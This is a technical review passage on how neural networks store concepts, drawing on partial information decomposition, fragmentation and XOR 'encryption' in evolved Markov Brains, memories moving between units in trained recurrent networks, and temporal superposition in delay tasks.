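Information that several units each hold separately is redundant, and information that they hold only jointly is synergistic. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced a framework for separating the two in 2010, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two units carry about a concept into a redundant part (Red), a part unique to each unit (Uni₁ and Uni₂) and a synergistic part (Syn). None of the four can be negative. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, give the equations that connect them to mutual information:

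I(u₁; c) = Red + Uni₁

I(u₂; c) = Red + Uni₂

I(u₁, u₂; c) = Red + Uni₁ + Uni₂ + Syn

For the exclusive-or, the first two lines equal 0, so the whole bit in the third line must be synergy. For the copies, all three lines equal 1. Subtracting the first from the third leaves Uni₂ + Syn = 0, so the whole bit is redundant.

Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns. Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* that mutual information alone fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy. Researchers used to call a group of units synergistic or redundant according to the sign of this difference, but it can be zero when both are present. In an example from *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), two variables both carry the same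 bit about a target and provide a second bit only together, through an exclusive-or with random noise.

Separating the two quantities requires a further definition. Researchers have proposed several, and the rotated code shows how much the result can depend on the choice. Each of its units carries 0.5 bit about a, and the pair carries 1 bit. Under the definition that Pakman and colleagues use, a unit has no unique information if the other unit is at least as useful for every decision that depends on a. The two units have exactly the same statistical relationship to a, so neither has unique information, and the decomposition is 0.5 bit of redundancy and 0.5 bit of synergy. One could reasonably object that h₁ reveals a only when h₂ is zero, and vice versa, so each unit contributes 0.5 bit of its own and there is neither redundancy nor synergy.

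### Measuring fragmentation

In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) calculate ordinary mutual information for groups of units instead of using this decomposition. They object that the decomposition relies on specific information, a quantity that is not additive. This objection applies to Williams and Beer's original version, but not to the definition that Pakman and colleagues use.

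Bohm and colleagues define fragmentation as the size of the smallest group of units that carries at least a fraction θ of a concept's entropy. With θ = 1, the group has to determine the concept completely. The exclusive-or has a fragmentation of 2, and the copied concept has a fragmentation of 1. If even the whole network carries too little information, they set fragmentation to −1.

They also look for every group that reaches the threshold without containing a smaller group that does. The copied concept has two such groups, {u₁} and {u₂}, so it is stored redundantly. Single units can still carry information about a concept whose fragmentation is 2. In the rotated code, a has a fragmentation of 2 at θ = 1, but each unit carries half a bit, so the fragmentation is 1 at θ = 0.5.

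The full results form a fragmentation matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each group of units. Eight units form 255 groups. The eight columns for single units correspond roughly to the table used to calculate the smearing sums. Because Hintze and colleagues took the sensors into account, an exclusive-or between a unit and a sensor could be detected from that table, but not one between two units.

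### Encrypted memories in Markov Brains

Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov Brains and plain recurrent networks, each with eight memory units. One task, n-Back, tested only memory. The agent received a random bit at every step, and its five outputs had to report the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 runs with Markov Brains, 100 produced a perfect agent.

Bohm and colleagues show the matrices of four perfect Markov Brains, which range from simple to complex. In two of them, a single memory unit determines each output, so every output has a fragmentation of 1. In the third, one output requires two units together, and in the fourth, one output requires three. Each of the other outputs requires only one.

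In the third brain, m₂ and m₇ form an exclusive-or code. Each unit alone carries 0 bits about the output, but together they carry 1 bit. Bohm and colleagues call this encryption because it works like a one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. Without the key, the result gives no information about the message. Either unit can be treated as the key to the other.

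The brain uses this code to delay a bit, x:

1. Unit m₆ holds x.
2. Unit m₂ copies x, and m₆ takes in the next bit, y.
3. Unit m₇ stores the exclusive-or of x and y, and m₂ copies y.
4. The output is the exclusive-or of m₇ and m₂. The two copies of y cancel out, leaving x.

The simplest of the four brains delays each bit by passing it along a chain of units. Encryption offers no obvious advantage here, but Bohm and colleagues say, without giving a count, that it is not rare among their evolved brains. It can also occur without being visible in the outputs. The second brain's outputs are unfragmented, but four of its internal units take part in a cycle of encryption and decryption.

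The bit x is completely hidden only because the inputs are fair, independent coin tosses. If each input were 1 only a tenth of the time, x would have an entropy of 0.47 bit, and m₇ alone would carry 0.21 bit of information about it. Inputs outside such experiments are rarely this random, so partly hidden codes are probably more common than completely hidden ones.

### Concepts that are not in memory at all

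The other task was a harder version of the block-catching task. Blocks were two, three or four columns wide, and the agent had to catch the narrowest, avoid the widest, and catch those of width three only if they were moving right. Bohm and colleagues show matrices for three perfect Markov Brains, covering concepts such as the block's size, its direction and whether to catch it. They calculated each matrix twice, once for the whole fall and once for its last quarter.

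The agents made every decision correctly, yet the eight memory units together left many of these concepts partly undetermined, even in the last quarter. Adding a unit to a group never reduces the group's information, so no smaller group fully determined these concepts either.

The simplest agent shows how this is possible. By the last quarter of the fall, it has already moved to the right place relative to the block, and a memory unit sets the direction in which the motors keep moving it. If the agent ever had the block's size in memory, it no longer does. Bohm and colleagues suggest that agents may also store information outside themselves, because where an agent moves affects what its sensors detect later. The column for all eight units distinguishes these cases from encryption, because an encrypted concept would still appear there.

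### The evolved recurrent networks

Bohm and colleagues show no fragmentation matrices for the recurrent networks, so their study does not establish how fragmented those networks' concepts were. They give only an indirect measure. For each unit and output, they found the groups of inputs and memory units whose values one step earlier determined its value, and drew an arrow to it from every member of those groups. When there is only one such group, the number of arrows into a unit equals its fragmentation.

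Bohm and colleagues compared the total number of arrows with robustness to mutation in agents that caught and avoided blocks perfectly. For each agent, they averaged the scores of 100 mutated copies. Agents with more arrows lost more performance, in both the Markov Brains and the recurrent networks. More complex Markov Brains could be fragile simply because they have more gates for mutations to hit. Bohm and colleagues note that this cannot explain the result in the recurrent networks, which all have the same number of weights.

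Still, the number of weights that matter can vary. A network that ignores most of its connections has fewer arrows and fewer places where a mutation can do harm, so its robustness may have nothing to do with how it stores concepts.

There is also reason to expect less perfect encryption in recurrent networks, because a single tanh unit, unlike a logic gate, cannot compute an exclusive-or in one step. If an output is on whenever a weighted sum of the memory units exceeds a threshold, the sum is higher on average when the output is on than when it is off. At least one memory unit must therefore have a different average in the two cases, and that unit alone carries some information about the output. A recurrent network can keep a concept encrypted for many steps, but it has to decrypt the concept at least partly before such an output can use it.

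The memory units in these recurrent networks passed on only a 0 or a 1 at each step, depending on the sign of the tanh. This makes joint states easy to count, but most trained recurrent networks pass on continuous values.

### The number of groups to test

A table of single units misses encrypted codes however carefully an experimenter estimates its entries. For the exclusive-or, the two zeros are correct. The information in a pair also depends on a three-way term, like the one in the formula for R:

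I(u₁, u₂; c) = I(u₁; c) + I(u₂; c) − I(u₁; u₂; c)

The last term is −1 bit for the exclusive-or and +1 bit for the copies, and the table does not contain it.

Testing every single unit and every pair can still miss information. Suppose c is 1 when an odd number of three independent units are on, and each unit is on half the time. Every single unit and every pair then carries 0 bits about c, while all three together carry 1 bit. The same construction works for any number of units, so ruling out every such code in a network with N units requires testing all 2ᴺ − 1 groups, which is over a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100.

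Bohm and colleagues reduce the work by starting with the smallest groups and stopping when they find one that is sufficient. If a pair among 100 units is sufficient, they test at most 5,050 groups. The search becomes impractical when only a large group holds the concept.

Larger groups also require more data. Eight binary units have 256 joint states, and the harder block task provides 3,720 moments from which to estimate their probabilities. Twenty units have over a million joint states. If the units varied freely, almost every state seen in 3,720 moments would occur only once, which would inflate the estimate of the information just as counting continuous values does.

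The number of terms in a partial information decomposition grows even faster, because each way groups can share information has a separate term. There are 4 terms for two units, 18 for three and 7,828,352 for six. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables.

One shortcut is O-information, a single number that is positive when redundancy dominates a set of variables and negative when synergy does. For u₁, u₂ and c together, it is −1 bit in the exclusive-or example and +1 bit in the copy example. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022) applied it to digit classifiers with 20 units in each hidden layer. But O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and experimenters must still choose which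 groups to test. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) searched all combinations, but only of up to ten variables.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

Bohm and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to small networks, and all the networks they studied evolved by mutation and selection. It is still an open question whether large networks trained by gradient descent encrypt their concepts. Studies of small trained networks show that the amount of synergy varies.

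Pakman and colleagues trained recurrent networks with five hidden units on an extended exclusive-or task. The network receives a point from one of several clusters arranged in a circle, where neighbouring clusters belong to opposite classes. The point disappears after one step, and the network must output its class ten steps after the point first appears. The researchers then decomposed the information that each pair of hidden units carried about the output.

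Networks with the same architecture and training method learned different solutions. In some, unique information was higher than synergy, and single units could classify large parts of the input space. In others, synergy was higher and no such units appeared. An experimenter looking for a localist unit might therefore succeed in one network and fail in another that does the same task equally well. However, high synergy does not prove encryption. Under Pakman and colleagues' definition, even the rotated code has half a bit of synergy, although each unit can be read separately.

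Proca and colleagues knocked out units in feedforward networks with two hidden layers of ten units. Some networks had learned to compute an exclusive-or, and others had learned to copy one of two inputs. Knocking out the most synergistic units reduced performance more than knocking out the least synergistic, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Training with dropout increased redundancy. The copying networks could then lose more than half of their units before performance suffered, but the exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic units.

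Proca and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on two versions of a task that involved deciding which of two signals was stronger. When training alternated between the versions, synergy was higher if they used different sets of inputs than if they used the same set. When a network learned one version after the other, it partly forgot the first and ended up with less synergy. This suggests that synergy increases when a network has to combine more kinds of information, but it doesn't show where the network stores any particular concept. According to the study's 2022 preprint, they measured information about the next layer as a whole and averaged synergy over pairs of units.

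Their estimator for the recurrent networks is also limited because it rescales each variable to follow a bell curve and then uses only the correlations between pairs of variables. It would find no information in a pure exclusive-or, where all these correlations are zero. The synergy it detected must therefore come from codes that are at least partly visible in these correlations.

More recent work, including *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), applies information decomposition to language models. For recurrent networks, *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) studies networks that store patterns and retrieve them through their recurrent connections. It decomposes the information in each unit's output by whether it comes from the other units, a separate input that carries the target pattern,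 or both. Redundancy here means that a unit's two inputs provide the same information about its output, not that two units hold copies of the same concept.

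## Memories that move between units in trained networks

One of the evolved Markov Brains delays a bit by passing it along a chain of hidden units, so the bit's location changes over time. Memories can also move in networks trained by gradient descent. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to remember three binary concepts for a few steps, and worked out which hidden units held each concept at each step. In the GRUs and LSTMs, a concept soon settled in one group of units. In the plain networks it often kept moving, mainly when the delay had been the same throughout training. In all three kinds of network, concepts occupied several units, which often held other concepts too.

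### Three concepts in twelve units

Each network has 12 recurrent units, which feed through one layer of weights into three outputs, one for each concept. In the memory task, the network receives readings from three sensors and must output whether each one deviated upwards or downwards from a mean. In the block task, a block moves past a camera, and the network must output whether it was small or large, bright or dark, and moving left or right. The block task is harder because the network has to combine readings from several sensors and moments.

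After the last informative input, the network receives only blank inputs (all zeros) during a delay, and it must answer when the delay ends. In five of the training conditions, the delay has a fixed length between 1 and 5 steps. In the sixth, it varies randomly between 1 and 5 steps from one sequence to the next.

Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of task, delay and architecture, or 720 in all. They stopped training each network when it reached 98% accuracy, and replaced any that had not reached it after 2,000 passes through the data. The three architectures can therefore be compared at about the same accuracy.

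These networks have 12 units for three bits, enough for each concept to have four units of its own, so a shortage of units cannot explain any sharing.

### How the method scores a unit

The method comes from an earlier study of feedforward networks, which have no memory. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that whatever the output of such a network reveals about the input must have passed through the hidden units. They divide these units into a group Y_R and the rest, Y₀, and define the relay information of the group as

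I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

Here X_in is the true value of the concept and X_out is the network's answer. The right-hand side is the information that the concept, the answer and the group have in common, for someone who already knows the values of all the other units. If the network always answers correctly, X_out is the same as X_in, and the formula becomes simpler:

I_R = I(X_in; Y_R | Y₀) = I(X_in; Y_R, Y₀) − I(X_in; Y₀)

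This is the information that all the units together carry about the concept, minus what the units outside the group carry without its help.

The formula gives a value for a group, not for a single unit. To rank the units, Hintze and Adami use a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Put all the units in Y_R.
2. Try moving each unit to Y₀, one at a time, and calculate how much relay information the remaining group has.
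3. Leave in Y₀ the unit whose removal costs the least, and return the others to Y_R.
4. Repeat until only one unit is left in Y_R.

A unit's score is the total relay information lost up to and including its removal, so units removed later score at least as high as those removed earlier. Repeating the search for each concept gives a table of 12 units by 3 concepts. What the units of a recurrent network store can change at every time step, so Hintze and colleagues calculate a separate table for each step.

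The method does not suit every recurrent task. If a network has to keep a running total of inputs that are each −1, 0 or 1, its hidden state depends on the entire history of inputs and does more than relay a concept to the output. But if the network only has to report at the end whether the total was positive or negative, the hidden state can again be treated as a channel from input to answer.

To check the method, Hintze and Adami built a digit classifier in which they knew where the information was. They trained ten small networks, one for each digit, with two hidden units each, then joined them into a single network with 20 hidden units without further training. The method correctly picked out the pair of units for each digit. In an ordinary network of the same size, trained on all ten digits at once, the scores showed no such structure.

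They also compared the greedy search with a search through every possible group of the 20 units. The full search took about 24 hours and the greedy one about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of the groups held more information than the greedy choice. This is a good result, although with about a million possible groups, several thousand could still be better.

### Shared units and partial knockouts

Hintze and colleagues classified the entries of each table as high or low to count how many concepts each unit relays. Concepts were distributed across several units in all three architectures and on both tasks. Gates therefore did not produce a localist code here, possibly because these tasks never require a network to forget one concept and keep another, which is when gates favour separate units.

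Hintze and colleagues give an example of how one unit could hold two concepts completely. The unit has four activation levels:

| Activation | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | dark | large |
| −0.2 | dark | small |
| 0.2 | bright | small |
| 1.0 | bright | large |

In this illustration, which does not come from a trained network, the sign of the unit's value gives the brightness and its distance from zero gives the size. If the four cases are equally common, the unit carries 1 bit about brightness and 1 bit about size. An output that applies a single threshold to the unit could recover the brightness but not the size. To recover the size, the network would need more units or another recurrent step.

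The knockouts tested whether the scores matter for behaviour. After a network had received all the information, the researchers set a group of its units to zero. They started with all 12 units, then shrank the group by removing the lowest-scoring units for one concept first. They used groups because the information was spread out and the networks could often tolerate disturbing a single unit. They used zeros instead of random noise because LSTM cell values, unlike those of tanh units, can go beyond −1 and 1, so the same noise would not affect the architectures equally.

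Knocking out the units for a concept reduced accuracy on that concept more than on the other two, in all three architectures and on both tasks. Accuracy on the other concepts also fell, especially when the group of units was large. One would expect this if units share concepts unequally. In the two-variable example from the first section, knocking out units would have damaged only one concept in the aligned code and both concepts equally in the rotated code.

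These knockouts support the method, but they do not cover all the networks. The memory-task results come from networks trained with random delays, where memories mostly stay in place even in the plain architecture. Hintze and colleagues do not report separate knockouts for plain networks with fixed delays, where memories move most. A convincing test of those networks would knock out a concept's units at one step and the same units at a later step, when the concept should have moved elsewhere.

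### Staying and moving

In one demonstration on the memory task, the three concepts arrive at steps 4, 7 and 10 of the 15 steps tabulated. In the GRU and the LSTM, each concept spreads through the units for about three steps after it arrives and then stays in the same units. In the plain network, different units hold the most information about a concept from one step to the next.

Hintze and colleagues measured this across all the networks by correlating the units' scores at different steps. A correlation of 1 would mean the information stayed in exactly the same units. The correlations were higher in GRUs and LSTMs than in plain networks, and a second measure, the overlap in information between steps, gave the same ranking. The size of the difference depended on the task. On the block task, the average correlations were all above about 0.85, even for plain networks, so the information moved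 little. On the memory task, the correlations varied far more.

Whether the delay during training was fixed or random also made a large difference. Plain networks trained with random delays kept information in place much as GRUs and LSTMs did. With a fixed delay of any length, information clearly moved between units.

A network with two units shows how a fixed delay permits movement. It stores two variables, a and b, each +1 or −1, and its units swap their contents at every step:

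u₁ → tanh(w u₂) and u₂ → tanh(w u₁)

As in the first section, a weight w greater than 1 lets the units hold the values s and −s against small disturbances. The signs of the two units are then:

| Steps since storage | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b |
| 1 | b | a |
| 2 | a | b |
| 3 | b | a |

If the delay is always 3 steps, the output for a can read u₂ and the output for b can read u₁. The network then makes no errors, so training does not penalise the swapping. But with a delay of 4 steps, each output reads the wrong variable and is right only half the time.

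This solution does not work with random delays. The state (s, −s) means that a is +1 and b is −1 after an even number of steps, but the reverse after an odd number, and no fixed output weights can give the right answer in both cases. Some movement can still work with random delays. For example, a concept can pass through several units if the output adds them all up and nothing else interferes with the sum. But a stationary memory is much more useful when the network must be able to answer at any of five moments.

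This example also suggests why the architectures differ. In a plain network, keeping a value in u₁ is as easy as moving it to u₂, because each takes one large weight. In a GRU or LSTM, the gates can simply keep a value in its unit, but to move it the network must write it again in another unit.

Movement can also look like smearing if an experimenter pools readings from different steps. In the swapping network, u₁ alternates between holding a and holding b. When even and odd steps are pooled, u₁ agrees with a in 75% of cases and carries only 0.19 bit of information about a. The same is true of u₁ and b, and of u₂ and either variable. Both units look weakly polysemantic, even though each holds exactly one variable at each step. The 2018 study of evolved agents summarised each unit's information about a concept in one number over an entire test, so some of the smearing it found in plain recurrent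 networks may have been movement.

### Sequential and persistent activity

*Understanding memories of the past in the context of different complex neural network architectures* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and Hintze, 2022) had already looked at where networks keep information about different moments in the past. It extended the measure R from the block-catching experiments to distinguish between those moments. Hintze and colleagues cite the paper for the possibility that a concept passes from one set of units to another at each step, and for the strong effect of variable delays.

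Neuroscientists have a similar debate about whether the same brain cells stay active for as long as a short-term memory lasts, or different cells become active one after another. Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks and found that activity ranged from sequential to nearly persistent, depending on properties of both the network and the task. The effect of the delay in the 2025 study is consistent with this result.

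Units can become active in sequence without a memory moving between them, though. Twelve units could become active one after another in every trial, regardless of what the network has to remember, while a thirteenth holds the concept throughout. Showing that the concept moves requires measuring information about it at each step, as Hintze and colleagues did.

Networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) found four types of solution. In one, the network settles into a stable state for each memory, and its units stay active during the delay. In another, the hidden state drifts slowly along a path, and each unit is active only briefly.

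The solution can also change during training. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), a network of 100 units learned to wait 150 milliseconds before responding. Early in training, it did this with a line of states in which its activity changed very slowly. With further training, the line disappeared and the network's activity followed a closed loop of states instead. This task requires the network to time its own response, so its solutions may not carry over directly to the 2025 experiment by Hintze and colleagues. But they stopped training each network as soon as it reached 98% accuracy, and with more training, some memories that moved might have settled, or some that stayed in place might have started to move.

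### Redundant units and the greedy search

Redundancy can distort the scores in the 12-by-3 table, which makes them harder to interpret. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that if two units hold copies of a concept, the greedy search removes one arbitrarily, gives it no credit, and gives full credit to the other. They considered a version that would follow every such tie, but left it out because they expected redundant groups to be uncommon.

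Their own results cast some doubt on this. In the ordinary digit network, many units had high scores, but removing any one of them had little effect, which they took as a sign of redundancy. They also expected that units that merely copy a working unit might be more common in recurrent networks.

There is a further problem, because this account of copies does not match the formula. Relay information counts only what the group adds to the units outside it. Once one copy is in Y₀, the other adds nothing, so by the formula removing the first copy loses the full bit. Hintze and Adami's description fits the ordinary mutual information between the concept and the units still in Y_R. For two copies and for an exclusive-or, the two quantities give opposite patterns of scores, shown here in the order of removal:

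| Code | Scores from ordinary information in Y_R | Scores from the relay formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the concept | 0 and 1 bit | 1 and 1 bit |
| Exclusive-or of two units | 1 and 1 bit | 0 and 1 bit |

Under one definition, a unit that scores zero may therefore be a spare copy, while under the other it may hold half of an encrypted code, which makes the unit essential to the network.

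Both definitions handle ties badly. In the rotated code from the first section, the unit that goes first scores 0.5 for a and the other scores 1, although they are equally informative. The last unit always gets the full total, so every concept appears to have a best unit, however evenly the network spreads it. Small changes in the order between two steps could also make a memory seem to move when the information in the units has barely changed.

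These worries would be easy to check for 12 units, which form only 4,095 groups. At the speed of the 2023 study, a full search would take about six minutes. Hintze and colleagues report no comparison with such a search for the recurrent networks.

### Graded values and unusual states

Sorting the scores into high and low ignores differences of degree within each class. In a network that has only the two units of the rotated code, the scores for each variable are 0.5 and 1. The 0.5 is classed as low and the 1 as high, so each variable seems to occupy a single unit. If we add ten idle units with scores of 0, the 0.5 is classed as high too, and each variable seems to occupy two units even though the code is the same. The finding that concepts use several units probably holds, but the number of units per concept depends on this sorting.

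A similar step may hide information within the units. Before calculating relay information, Hintze and Adami reduced each unit's activations to two classes, using clustering to make the two groups as compact as possible. Earlier work from the same group had split the values at the median, which forces every unit to be "on" exactly half the time. If the 2025 study also used clustering, the four-level unit would keep its bit about brightness and lose the one about size, just as the packed code loses a variable when only the sign is kept. The method would then miss the kind of sharing that the example illustrates.

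The knockouts also have a weakness. Hintze and colleagues used principal component analysis to project the hidden states of one plain network trained on the memory task onto two dimensions. The states formed eight clusters, one for each combination of the three binary concepts. The researchers suggest that each cluster is an attractor, a state to which the network returns after a small disturbance.

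As in the rotated code, setting units to zero can put such a network in an abnormal state, here one between the clusters. The network may return to the right cluster during the remaining steps, making the knockout appear harmless even if the units held information. Or it may move to a wrong cluster, which can reduce performance on a concept even when most of the information about it was in other units. A gentler test would replace a unit's value with its value from another sequence, which at least keeps each unit within its normal range.

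Hintze and Adami were aware of the difficulty, pointing out that fixing a unit at 1 does nothing if it is always at 1 but may do a lot of damage if it is normally at −1. They fixed units at zero because this comes closest to removing them from the network. Even so, relay information predicted the damage fairly well in their feedforward networks. In a regression that also accounted for group size, it explained at least 75% of the variation in the joined network and at least 45% in the ordinary one.

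Hintze and colleagues also used the clusters to check the recurrent method. When they removed the lowest-scoring units from the analysis one by one, the clusters for the concept in question became more distinct, whereas removing units at random did not have this effect. The check is not entirely independent, because they had already used the method to select the remaining units for their information about that concept. It also relies on three measures of cluster separation, and the paper gives the direction of two of them backwards. A lower Davies–Bouldin score and a higher Calinski–Harabasz score normally indicate better separation.

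### Movement and long delays

Hintze and colleagues suggest that the movement of memories between units reflects plain networks' difficulty in preserving information over long sequences, and that this difficulty probably contributes to their weaker performance when delays are long. Their experiment gives this conjecture little support, because the longest delay in training was 5 steps and every plain network in the comparison had learned its task to 98% accuracy.

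A memory can move between units without fading, as in the two-unit network, which swaps its variables at every step and could do so indefinitely. Hintze and colleagues also describe the information in plain networks as diffusing randomly, but it must follow much the same route in every sequence, because otherwise the fixed output weights could not recover the concepts after the delay. The next section describes a case where the movement amounts to a regular rotation. Plain networks trained with random delays mostly kept their memories in place, so the architecture does not make movement inevitable.

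Hintze and colleagues also mention an older explanation for the trouble with long delays. Gradient descent has to trace an error back through every step between the answer and the relevant input. Over many steps, the error signal tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control, so the network may never learn to store the information. GRUs and LSTMs reduce this problem. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* also links the difficulty to learning. It derives a critical learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) that depends on the length of the delay. Above this rate, the network cannot learn the task. Tests on about 80,000 trained networks supported the result.

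One could test the conjecture by training plain networks on longer and longer delays and checking whether those whose memories move more are also more likely to fail. Testing trained networks on unfamiliar delays would not be enough, because a network can fail that test without losing its memories. The swapping network still holds both memories after one extra step, but it fails because its outputs read the wrong units.

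## Delayed recall with more to remember than there are units

The trained networks in the previous section had more units than they needed. But a recurrent network can run short of units even if it receives only one number at each step, because it may have to store many past values of that number. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained such networks in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*. If most inputs are zero, a network can store more past inputs than it has units, but the direction that represents each input in the hidden state then changes from one step to the next. Their theory builds on what Elhage and colleagues found about superposition in networks without memory.

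### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and b is a constant (the bias) for each output. Each feature is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five features and two hidden units. If the features are rarely 0, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignores the other three. If the features are usually 0 (sparse), the network stores all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

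Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring corners are 144° apart. Suppose the directions have length 1, one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimates are 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values without changing the correct estimate. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the small positive values, but it would reduce the correct estimate to 0.69. Trained networks use a slight negative bias and make the directions a little longer to compensate.

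Errors can arise when two features are active at once. If they are neighbours, their estimates are both 1.31 and the rest are negative, which is still roughly right. If they are 144° apart, each estimate falls to 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. Adding the bias of −0.31 leaves only the inactive feature's estimate positive, so the network would output that feature and neither of the active ones.

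Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an even smaller case to show why sparsity makes this worthwhile. Two independent features, each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one hidden unit with the value h = f₁ − f₂. The network estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are right unless both features are active, which makes h 0 and both estimates wrong. This happens with probability p², so the total squared error averages 2p². If the unit instead stores only f₁ and the network always estimates f₂ as 0, the error averages p. For p = 0.01, the average error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network that stores only f₁ estimates f₂ as p instead of 0.

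The ReLU is essential here. However sparse the two features are, the best linear formula recovers only half the variance of each from h, and Elhage and colleagues found that a fully linear network never gains by storing more independent features than it has dimensions. This matters for localisation because experimenters often look for a concept with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to the activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score doesn't prove that a feature is absent. The network's own ReLU may still recover the feature almost perfectly.

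The ReLU acts only on the outputs, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis, and the pentagon can turn to any angle. At every angle, each of the two units responds to at least four of the five features.

### Each age of an input as a separate feature

Sharma and colleagues used the k-delay task, in which the network receives a number at every step and has to output the number it received k steps earlier. They began with a network without any nonlinear function, whose hidden state starts at zero:

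hₜ = Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ

Writing out the first three steps shows what the state contains:

h₁ = Wₓx₁

h₂ = WₕWₓx₁ + Wₓx₂

h₃ = Wₕ²Wₓx₁ + WₕWₓx₂ + Wₓx₃

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by Wₕ once more and adds the new input. In general,

hₜ = Σ Wₕˢ Wₓ xₜ₋ₛ, summed over s from 0 to t − 1

Here s is the age of an input, the number of steps since it arrived. The vector wₛ = WₕˢWₓ is the feature direction for inputs of age s. This sum has the same form as the one for networks without memory, except that the features are now inputs of different ages.

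For a delay of k, the network needs k + 1 features, one for each input of age 0 to k. Two units can hold two features at right angles. For a delay of 1, the network can put each new input in unit 1 and move it to unit 2 at the next step, much like the simplest of Bohm and colleagues' Markov Brains. For longer delays, the network has to either forget some inputs or fit more than two features into two dimensions. Sharma and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions "temporal superposition", and use "spatial superposition" for the kind in the pentagon.

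As an example, let Wₕ turn the hidden state by 60° and multiply its length by 0.9, and let Wₓ = (1, 0). Suppose the delay is 3. An input of age 3 then points along unit 1 with a factor of −0.729, so the output can simply be unit 1 multiplied by −1.37. An input of 1, with no other inputs before or after it, has the following effects:

| Age of the input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
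| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.37 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| 2 | −0.41 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.73 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.41 |

The output is correct at age 3 but wrong at all the other ages shown, where it should be 0. Other inputs can also interfere. Suppose an input of 1 arrived three steps ago and an input of 0.729 arrives now. The old input contributes (−0.729, 0) and the new one contributes (0.729, 0), so the hidden state is (0, 0), as if the network had never received any input. From then on the state depends only on later inputs, and no readout can recover either number.

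The example also shows that a knockout's effect can depend on its timing. Each entry in the next table is the network's output at age 3 if an experimenter sets one unit to zero for a single step, when the input has the given age. The correct output is 1.

| Age at the knockout | Unit 1 set to zero | Unit 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

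An experimenter who knocked out each unit just before the answer would conclude that unit 1 stores the input and unit 2 does nothing. But one or two steps earlier, knocking out unit 2 does three times as much damage as knocking out unit 1. The memory moves between the units, as it did in many of the plain networks trained with fixed delays. Here, each unit also carries a mixture of other inputs from different time steps, so a knockout harms recall of some inputs more than others.

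### Two kinds of interference

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways inputs can disturb one another. In projection interference, the readout picks up an input of the wrong age. The first table has several cases, such as the output of 0.56 one step too early.

In composition interference, several inputs add up to a state that resembles the one a different input would produce. In the example, an input of 0.45 now and one of 0.56 two steps ago give the same hidden state as a single input of 0.5 one step ago. In the extreme case, two inputs produce the zero state, as if there had been no input. A different readout can reduce projection interference, but it cannot separate two histories that lead to exactly the same state.

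Both kinds appear in the formula for the network's average error. Let aₛ be the output that an input of 1 causes at age s. Each input is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and the nonzero values have mean μ and mean square ν. After the first k steps, the expected squared error at each step is

pν(aₖ − 1)² + pν Σ aₛ² + p²μ² Σ aₛaᵣ − 2p²μ² Σ aₛ

where the first and last sums run over all ages except k, and the middle one runs over all pairs of different ages s and r.

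The first term is the error in the answer, which is zero if an input of age k produces the right output. The second is the cost of projection interference. Since it contains squares, it penalises positive and negative leaks equally. The third term comes from composition interference. It increases the error when two inputs push the output in the same direction and reduces it when they push in opposite directions, so it favours feature directions that are spread out. The last term, the mean correction, reduces the error when leaks are positive. If the inputs are positive on average, such leaks raise the output by a roughly constant amount, which makes up for the missing bias.

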